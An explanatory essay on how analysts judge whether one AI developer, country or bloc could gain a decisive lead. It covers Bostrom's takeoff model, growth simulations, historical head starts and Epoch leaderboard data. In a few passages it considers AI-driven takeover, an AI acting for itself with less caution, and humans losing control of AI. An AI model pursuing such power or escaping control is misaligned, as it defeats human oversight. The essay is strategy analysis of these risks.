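# How analysts reason about whether one AI developer could gain a decisive lead

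## What a decisive lead is, and how to study one without predicting it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. At any moment one of them is somewhat ahead. In most industries a lead like that fades, because rivals copy or reverse-engineer the product or hire away the engineers. Some analysts think AI could be an exception, because a good enough system could do the work of AI researchers and help its owner build a better system, which would do the research better still. If that feedback were strong, the leading developer might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up with it or effectively oppose it.

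Most analysts who study the possibility of a decisive lead ask what would have to be true for it to happen and whether anyone should prepare, without predicting that it will happen. They have used historical comparison, economic simulation, detailed stories about the near future, surveys of forecasters and strategy papers. All of this work involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether AI progress will speed up sharply, whether one organisation would stay ahead while it did, and whether its lead would give it lasting power over everyone else.

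### Leads and advantages

A capability lead is the distance between one developer's best AI system and the best system any rival has. Analysts measure it in time (rivals need seven months to match the leader) or in ability (the leader's system completes work that the others cannot). A seven-month lead is a larger gap in ability when the field is progressing quickly than when it is progressing slowly. A capability lead alone does not give the developer power over anyone.

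The usual term for this power is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an actor whose technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That standard is very high, and it changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may take much more than the ability to destroy. For example, a state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate its rivals without being able to govern them.

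Having a decisive strategic advantage is also different from using it. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, distinguishes the advantage from what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. Whoever holds the advantage could create a singleton or decline to. The guide also cautions that AI systems might together outproduce all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies.

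Advocates of racing for such a position tend to avoid the term. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, instead uses the phrase "robust military superiority". Superiority could mean domination or something much weaker, so it helps to check which one an author means.

Decisive economic advantage is a newer idea. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a regime in which economic feedback reinforces the leader's advantage. Better AI earns the leader more income, which pays for more computing hardware and wider use, and wider use improves the AI further. Barring a large outside shock, the policies available to the follower then cannot restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma does not claim that the leader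 can coerce anyone or that the regime must last forever.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that widens on its own, so a bloc that is 10% richer than its rival can have one if the 10% compounds, but a bloc that is ten times richer lacks one if the rival is steadily catching up. Sytsma accordingly allows that a decisive strategic advantage could produce an economic one but does not require it, and leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance.

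### Company, country or bloc

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify who the actor is, and what it means to claim that someone could gain a decisive lead depends on the actor. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* frames its thesis around a state superpower, Sytsma models two economic blocs, and everyday talk about "the AI race" is often about companies.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) works through all of these cases on economic grounds alone, setting aside the chance that other countries would intervene by force. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and the author calls the piece speculative. The argument starts from growth. Countries today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn output into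 more labour and labour into more output, and its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. In Forethought's toy version, output follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is then kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the largest one ends up with nearly everything. (Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.)

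Trade makes it harder for a single country to gain a decisive lead, because countries that trade with one another behave like one economy. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would lose to a bloc made up of the other three quarters, so it would need more than half. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take it there, but the argument relies heavily on one historical case. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. A literal eightfold rise from 25% is impossible, but the figure works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.

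Technology also spreads between countries. American firms would compete to sell AI services to German factories, for example, and the new robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies. Forethought doubts that the US is coordinated enough to do so, unless a small group had seized power and wanted to block the sales.

A bloc has an easier start because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. But they need cohesion, since each member has to give up some trade and may worry that a smaller majority inside the bloc will later use the same strategy against it. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could settle that worry.

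A company starts from much further back. In a 2014 reply printed with Katja Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold jump. That weakens the objection, though a hundredfold jump is still large.

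To outgrow the world in Forethought's scenario, a company must monopolise frontier AI and then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly lapses. If it starts with $1 trillion of machinery, a generous assumption, against the $400 trillion that everyone else owns, and has nine months, its machinery must double every month (2⁹ = 512). Forethought estimates that the doubling time soon after AI reaches human level is about a year, although it says in a later note that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has first improved a great deal further. It would be easier for a company than for a country to refuse deals that leak its technology, but the company's government would have strong security reasons to step in. Forethought concludes that one company outgrowing the world is plausible but unlikely.

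News that an American company is six months ahead is evidence about that company's capability lead, but treating it as evidence about American power requires further assumptions about what the government will do and how fast the technology will spread.

### Four statements about one event

Analysts make quite different kinds of statements about the same possible event, such as one AI developer dominating all its rivals by the end of 2035.

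- A scenario: "In 2031 a developer hands its research over to its own AI, its lead grows from three months to two years, and by the end of 2035 it dominates all its rivals."
- A forecast: "There is a 2% chance that one developer will dominate all its rivals by the end of 2035."
- A conditional probability: "If AI progress speeds up sharply, there is a 4% chance that one developer will dominate all its rivals by the end of 2035."
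- A share of simulation runs: "One developer dominates all its rivals by the end of 2035 in 30% of runs."

One analyst could write all four without contradiction. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, and it need not carry a probability. AI 2027, a detailed story about a fictional leading company, is an example. Writing a scenario forces its author to check that the pieces fit together. Adding events makes the scenario more vivid but less likely, because each event also has to come true.

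A forecast states how likely an outcome is, and it can be scored against later events, though usually only together with many other forecasts. A forecaster may have been unlucky if one event she put at 2% happens, but she is bad at forecasting if a fifth of all such events happen. The conditional probability does not measure how likely its condition is, so someone who thinks a sharp acceleration is nearly impossible can accept the 4% without alarm.

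Readers most often mistake the share of runs for a forecast. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the modeller writes down equations, gives each uncertain input a range, and has a computer run the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The share depends on the ranges. Suppose one developer ends up dominant in a model whenever a single input, the strength of some feedback, is above zero. If the modeller draws that input evenly from −1 to 1, dominance appears in 50% of runs. If the range is −1 to 0.25, the share falls to 20%, though nothing about the world has changed. A share of runs is a probability only if the modeller chose the ranges, and the odds within them, to match how likely each value really is. Sytsma, whose RAND simulation draws its uncertain inputs evenly from wide ranges, says the results are not precise quantitative forecasts.

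Modellers face deep uncertainty, which means that analysts cannot agree on the right model or on probabilities for its inputs. Nobody has measured how strongly human-level AI would feed back into its own improvement. So modellers vary their assumptions widely and look for conclusions that hold under most of them.

Another starting point is a base rate, meaning how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases. Christiano replies to Bostrom with a base-rate argument. New technologies typically spread through the whole world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition, so anyone who expects AI to behave differently needs to explain what makes it unusual. The difficulty is choosing which past cases to compare AI with, because counting cases can't settle that choice. Inventions in general have very rarely given a small group control of the world. Encounters between armies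 with very unequal technology seem to have given small groups control more often. Some readers of KatjaGrace's guide cite Cortés and Pizarro, and others answer that those conquests owed much to disease and local allies.

### A chain of three probabilities

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct from public statements how people reason when they expect the first developer of vastly superhuman AI to win outright. AI that automates AI research produces an insurmountable lead. The lead yields new weapons and industrial capacity, and with them a decisive strategic advantage. The holder then neutralises its opponents. The opening claim does two jobs at once, though. Research could speed up at four companies together and leave none of them ahead for long, so the acceleration and the lead deserve separate numbers:

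P(dominance by this route) = P(sharp acceleration) × P(one developer stays ahead, if progress accelerates) × P(lasting dominance, if both of those hold)

With purely illustrative probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three steps, the whole chain has a 2% chance of happening, even though no single step looks far-fetched.

The breakdown helps to locate disagreements. Someone who expects rivals to copy quickly would put a lower number on staying ahead. Amadori and colleagues describe two doctrines whose adherents would put a lower number on dominance. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without letting one actor prevail militarily over the rest. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept the fast progress but expect humans to lose control of the AI, which would prevent its developer from dominating anyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*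 adds a condition at the same step, that the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage unless other actors quickly check it.

Modest disagreements about each probability also multiply, so two analysts can reach very different answers without either making an outlandish estimate. An analyst who assigns 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 gets 12.8%, while one who assigns 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.2%, which is sixty-four times smaller.

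Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a sharp acceleration comes in two equally likely forms. In the moderate form, nobody stays ahead, and a lead would not bring dominance anyway. In the extreme form, a developer has a 0.4 chance of staying ahead and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of lasting dominance. Averaged over the two forms, the chance of staying ahead is 0.2, as before. If a developer has stayed ahead, the acceleration must have been extreme, so the chance of dominance is 0.4 and the answer is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%. An analyst who instead averaged the chance of dominance over the two forms would use 0.2 and report 2%. The 2% is too low because both steps depend on how extreme the acceleration is, which makes them correlated.

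Correlation can also lower the overall probability. A conspicuous lead might frighten rivals and governments into acting together. If that cuts the chance of dominance to 0.1, the overall probability falls to 1%.

Leaving out a route to dominance can only make the estimate too low. The chain includes only dominance that follows a sharp acceleration with one developer in front throughout. In Sytsma's model, an economic lead can also widen without self-improving AI, through reinvestment in hardware and learning from wide use. If there is a 0.5 chance of no sharp acceleration, and a 0.02 chance that one developer reaches dominance without one, this route adds one percentage point and raises the total from 2% to 3%. The chain also omits the case where a follower steals the leader's system and finishes first.

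### When a small chance is worth acting on

Risk analysts call an improbable outcome with consequences large enough to affect today's decisions a tail risk. The simplest rule for dealing with one compares expected saving with cost. Let p be the probability of the outcome, H the loss if it happens, f the fraction of that loss a precaution would remove, and C the cost of the precaution. The expected saving is p × f × H. The precaution pays when that exceeds C, which is to say when

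p > C/(fH)

A hypothetical government would lose $10 trillion if a foreign developer came to dominate. It can spend $10 billion to protect its own AI companies better against theft and watch foreign progress more closely, which it believes would cut the expected loss by a tenth. The threshold probability is $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1%. If the probability of foreign dominance, p, is 2%, the expected saving is $20 billion, twice the cost. At 0.5% the saving is $5 billion, so the programme isn't worth its cost. The government doesn't need to settle whether p is 2% or 6%, since both are above the threshold. But the threshold depends on f, the fraction of the loss the programme removes, which is usually as much of a guess as p. If the programme removes only a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold rises to 5%.

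The standard worry about this rule is that a large enough H can justify any expense at any probability above zero. If an analyst counts a country's whole future prosperity as part of the loss, and H becomes a thousand times larger, the threshold in the example drops from 1% to one in 100,000. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who has no weapon and gets the wallet by promising an astronomical reward. It is doubtful that anyone can tell one chance in 100,000 from one in ten million for an event without precedent, so the decision depends entirely on the size of H.

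People can cite the same enormous loss to support opposite policies, such as a crash programme to win the race or a treaty to stop it. The rule also assumes that the precaution does not add to the danger. If a crash programme makes rivals hurry, f may be negative, and then a larger H counts against the programme.

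## Bostrom's comparison of head starts with the speed of the transition

To estimate the chance that one developer stays ahead, analysts need to know how large leads usually are and how much can happen before a rival catches up. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leading project's head start over the next one with the length of the takeoff. He defines the takeoff as AI's transition from roughly human ability to what he calls strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. If the head start is longer than the takeoff, the leader completes the transition before the runner-up begins it.

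### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In Bostrom's scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, or at most weeks, so the first project would almost certainly complete it before a second began. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and Bostrom thinks one project could go through it alone or several could do so at the same time.

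Even when two projects' takeoffs overlap, the leader can end up far ahead. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff in which one project starts six months before another. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point beyond which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes the top and starts downhill.

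The steepness of the last stretch comes from a ratio that Bostrom sets out in the preceding chapter:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover is the point at which the system takes over from human engineers as the main source of that effort. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If the system supplies all the effort, its ability grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, and faster than that when recalcitrance falls as ability rises. In Bostrom's worked example, a system doubles in ability every 18 months on outside effort alone. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times more capable.

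Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and he calls the ratio "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its parts. He does give reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. The last obstacle might be a single missing insight, for example, or a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. He also concedes that a transition this fast has no precedent, which makes its base rate zero, and that he can't exclude a slow takeoff. So the length of the takeoff, on which everything else in the argument depends, is a judgement. (Forethought has since tried to put probabilities on the feedback.)

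### Head starts in past technology races

To gauge how long head starts last, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important, and estimates how long the second country took to match the first.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
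| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb fits the 1955 test of the first Soviet bomb that got most of its power from fusion. The figure looks wrong if the lag is measured to the Soviet test of 1953, which involved only some fusion.

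Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But of the lags in the six races he uses, three are four months or less and three are at least three years, so the median of 20 months isn't close to any of them. If an AI takeoff lasted one year, a lag like the fission bomb's would mean the leader finished before the follower started, while a lag like the satellite's would mean both projects were in takeoff together for eight months. The six races also involve the same two countries over thirty years, and four of them are about rockets, so they are not really independent observations.

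Older monopolies lasted far longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years by making it a capital crime to reveal the techniques. Europeans mastered porcelain more than a thousand years after the Chinese did. Lags have shrunk since then because knowledge travels faster. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI than missiles are, since mathematical inventions don't require new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept their lead through secrecy until academics discovered the ideas in 1976 and 1978.

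Bostrom doubts that lags between projects will disappear. One project may happen to pick a better approach, and a rival that sees this may still need many months to switch. A reader of KatjaGrace's guide objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could just run it, but another replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. Bostrom mentions in an endnote that an AI could be especially easy to steal, because it is software and fits on a portable drive.

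Diffusion can also slow down as a lead grows, because a follower who is far behind may not understand the leader's latest methods or may lack the equipment they run on. Using an AI in place of a research staff can slow diffusion too, since competitors can't hire it away as they could a disgruntled employee.

### Turning months into ability

Suppose that the ability of AI systems doubles every T months and that the follower is L months behind. The leader has then had L/T more doublings, so the ratio of its ability to the follower's is

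ratio = 2^(L/T)

With a lead of three months and a doubling time of six months, the ratio is 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If the doubling time is one month, the same lead gives a ratio of 2³, or 8.

The formula assumes that the follower accelerates as the leader did, L months later. For example, suppose two projects each double their AI's ability every six months, one is three months ahead, and each switches to monthly doublings when its AI reaches a certain level. In the three months after the leader switches, its AI's ability grows eightfold while the follower's grows 1.4-fold, so the ratio between them rises from 1.4 to 8. The follower then reaches the same level and speeds up too, and the ratio stays at 8. If the follower never speeds up, the ratio passes 1,400 within a year of the leader's switch and keeps growing.

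If progress later slows down again, most of the gap closes. Suppose the leader runs out of easy improvements and goes back to doubling every six months. The follower keeps doubling monthly for another three months before it hits the same obstacle, and by then the ratio between them is back to 1.4. The leader is therefore much more capable than anyone else only temporarily. Whether it gains lasting power depends on what it can do before the gap closes, and factories and weapons take time to build even with a very good designer.

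Bostrom's worked example has no such slowdown, because ability grows faster and faster without limit. A follower three months behind faces a ratio of about 1.2 when the leader reaches the crossover, about 4 after 17 months and about 33 after 17.9 months. The last figure is not a serious prediction, since Bostrom expects the example's assumptions to fail as a system approaches physical limits, if not sooner, but it illustrates how a lead that looks harmless for more than a year can become enormous in a few weeks.

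The formula also doesn't specify what capability ratio would be enough for domination. A system eight times as capable might do eight times as much research in a month, which may not be enough to overpower anyone. But a ratio of 1.4 could be enough in a contest where the better side nearly always wins.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The fission bomb is the natural test of whether a large lead brings lasting dominance. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly from the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. The United States used the bomb on two cities during that period. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during the monopoly and for a while afterwards, or could have obtained one. It ended up in a forty-year standoff instead, and people disagree about why.

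One explanation is that the monopoly was too weak. Bombs then had yields of around 20 kilotons, the United States had few of them at first, and aircraft had to carry them past Soviet air defences. As one reader of Katja Grace's guide argues, the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities would probably have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. If that is right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, and the case can't show what a country with one would do.

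*My Takeaways From AI 2027* instead credits moral restraint. It says the United States could have attacked in 1947 and won automatically, but held back because its leaders weren't monstrous enough to do it. Some well-informed people did want a war. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised RAND from 1948, was confident that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb's design. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he expected a Soviet arsenal to make war inevitable, so he recommended a preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell spent a few years advocating the threat of war. But neither man had to carry out the plan, and Bostrom notes that von Neumann may have talked this way partly to impress anti-communist hawks. Their views are evidence that some clever people thought the advantage was usable, but they fall well short of showing that it was.

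Bostrom emphasises that conquering the world by nuclear war would have meant almost unthinkable losses of lives and money, even for the winner. A country so advanced that it could disarm everyone else at the press of a button, without hurting anybody, would lose far less and be much more tempted to strike first. He adds that states are usually cautious, and that people plotting to seize power have to worry about a smaller group of plotters pushing them out afterwards. An AI acting on its own behalf might be less cautious, and if it were a single agent, it would have no fellow plotters to fear.

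The United States also tried to trade its nuclear monopoly for a settlement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would have given up their UN Security Council vetoes on matters related to nuclear weapons. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. The Americans also didn't know how long their monopoly would last. Asterisk describes predictions of how soon other countries would get the bomb as a crucial driver of policy, since a government that expects its monopoly to last fifteen years has much less reason to act drastically than one that expects four.

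A more powerful technology might have produced a different outcome if the weapon was too weak, and a less restrained government might have done so if American restraint was the reason. A single case can't settle which explanation is right, but it does count against the idea that a lead of several years in a powerful technology brings dominance almost automatically. The United States also already made up a large fraction of the world economy. KatjaGrace points out that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, it would have been hard for any small group involved in the project to do so, and an AI company is closer to the small group.

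### Sudden jumps in technology

A project can get far ahead by growing faster than its rivals for a long time, or by making one big jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such jumps in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Its researchers examined 37 technological trends, including the power of explosives and the time needed to cross the Atlantic, and calculated how many years each jump would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Large jumps evidently occur, but these figures don't give a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps.

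But they don't always produce long leads. The list includes the first intercontinental missile, and Bostrom estimates that the second country was only four months behind. It also includes the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858 that was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially.

### Whose progress speeds up

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would take off in one place or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought a single system could improve itself far beyond everything else, while Hanson expected many projects to advance together, as they had in earlier economic revolutions. According to Katja Grace, Hanson thinks the debate depends on whether AI has architectural innovations, meaning single design choices with very large effects. Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years and never saw a choice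 of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In his experience, getting lots of details right mattered much more. If AI improves that way, one team is unlikely to find something that puts it years ahead.

Yudkowsky answers a different worry, that nothing could pass through the human range so quickly. He argues that a village idiot and Einstein are practically the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people think of them as opposite ends. AI could improve slowly for years while still looking stupid, and then go from below the idiot to above Einstein in about a month. This may well be true, but it leaves open whether three other projects would do the same in that month. KatjaGrace adds, in support of Hanson, that most of the improvement in the leading system before the crossover comes from the rest of the world,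 which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Christiano developed the case for shared progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that already has a large effect. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with Bostrom's fast takeoff. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a moderate takeoff, in which a single winner is possible.

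Christiano and Bostrom disagree less than it first appears. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He could imagine a company with 0.01% of the world's resources ending up with 90% if those resources were drastically revalued, for instance because AI research suddenly became most of the economy, but he didn't think this was likely. Another reader objected that a project wouldn't need half the world economy if it could overpower the main armies or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain in productivity would leave a billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

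In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019), who later co-wrote AI 2027, argues that a single project could win even if Christiano was right about the pace. He starts from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo argues that in the industrial era, a great power with a thirty-year lead over everyone else could have conquered them. He admits that he is no historian, but he thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910, and he says the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead would be between three years and about four months.

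In Kokotajlo's toy model, the lead comes from secrecy. Each project can use every public innovation plus the ones it has kept to itself, so the leading project can have access to more innovations than anyone else even though the rest of the world combined produces them faster. He thought this could work because leaks and spying depend on people and human institutions, which wouldn't speed up ten or a hundred times along with the research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. AI projects could also live on investors' money for years without selling anything that rivals might copy. They are also less prone to leaks than whole economies, such as Britain's, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such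 a world at 30% or more.

In Kokotajlo's illustration, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster than in that era, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. The six-month lead reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least sixty times faster, near the upper end of his range.

A few months later he withdrew the argument, calling one of its key steps "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He still believed that a gradual takeoff could have a single winner, but he now thought a strong automatic force worked against this to the extent that many projects take part in the takeoff.

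The doubling formula suggests where such a force could come from. A leader who is three months ahead at a six-month doubling time is half a doubling ahead, or 1.4 times as capable. Suppose that useful AI research tools go on sale and every project moves to monthly doublings on the same day. The leader is still 1.4 times as capable, but the follower now needs only two weeks to reach the leader's current level. The lead in months shrinks by the same factor as research speeds up. The ratio rises to 8 only if each project has to reach the required level with its own AI before it can speed up, because the three-month lead then spans three monthly doublings. Hanson and Christiano expect something closer to the first case, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky something closer to the second.

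A leader might sell an older system and keep its best one for its own researchers. Suppose the older system lets the follower double every two months, while the leader doubles every month. The follower then makes up the half-doubling it is missing in one month instead of three. After that it doubles monthly too, and the leader's advantage settles at twofold. So by selling tools only half as good as its own, the leader gives up most of the eightfold advantage it could have had by selling nothing.

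KatjaGrace doubts that successful projects will decide strategically whether to sell their technology or hoard it, because she expects one option to be obviously better in the circumstances. For example, the inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to try to seize power alone, even if it looked like a promising way to speed up further inventions. An AI company that needs customers to pay for its next system is in much the same position, but a government-funded project could keep its technology to itself.

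## How long AI developers have held the lead since 2023

Bostrom drew his examples of head starts from bombs and rockets because nobody had yet kept a record of who was ahead in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, now keeps one. Its Epoch Capabilities Index puts models released since early 2023 on a single scale, so readers can see which model was best on a given day and how long another company took to catch up.

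### From many tests to one score

Developers and academics test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark rarely stays useful for long. The best models of 2026 get nearly everything right on tests that GPT-4 failed in 2023, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on the tests that are still hard. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

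Epoch AI, in its *Methodology*, gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The score it expects a model to get is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same models should score 39% and 59%.

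Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from results on more than 50 benchmarks. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch does not use information about who made a model, when, or with how much computing power in the calculation.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks stop being informative. A model at 169 should score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 should score 99.8%, a difference of about one question in 200. On WeirdML, they should score 87% and 91%. Comparing the best models therefore depends on the minority of benchmarks that are still hard for them. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

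### The record-setting models

GPT-4 went to the top of the index on March 14, 2023, and stayed there for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84.

Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Epoch ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. But Epoch's table for its study of leads puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.29 to 161.00. The uncertainty ranges for both models run from about 158 to 170, so it isn't clear which company led that month.

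OpenAI was ahead again by September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, 162. Astra led for 67 days, from the start of its release on September 3 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Fable 5.2 scored 174 against a revised 169 for Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic held the lead alone for about eight days. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, and Zvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that it matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

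Other measures rank different models first. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, three points behind. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of professional tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Even within Epoch's index, Lee found that the September leader trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Software engineering probably matters more than mathematics for whether AI can speed up AI research, so a company could lead overall while trailing in an ability that would help extend its lead.

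### Counting companies instead of models

The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, wrote that the lead had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4. That is true of models, but the count includes times when a company replaced its own leading model, as OpenAI did when it released o1 after o1-mini. Leads are much longer when counted by company in Epoch's data from the release of o1-mini to mid-June 2026.

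| Company in front | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | mid-June 2026 or later | at least 187 |

OpenAI led for all but 45 of those 642 days. Its last stretch in the lead is the least certain because it depends on a gap of 0.3 points. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.85, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.55. If the scores had been reversed, Anthropic would have led for four weeks.

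So the seven-week median greatly understates how long one company can stay in first place. But OpenAI's seven-month run doesn't mean it was seven months ahead, because a company can stay in first place for years with a lead of a few weeks if it keeps improving its models. The capability lead in time is how long a rival needs to match a particular model, which we can also calculate from Epoch's scores.

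| OpenAI model | Released | First rival model to match its score | Days until the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
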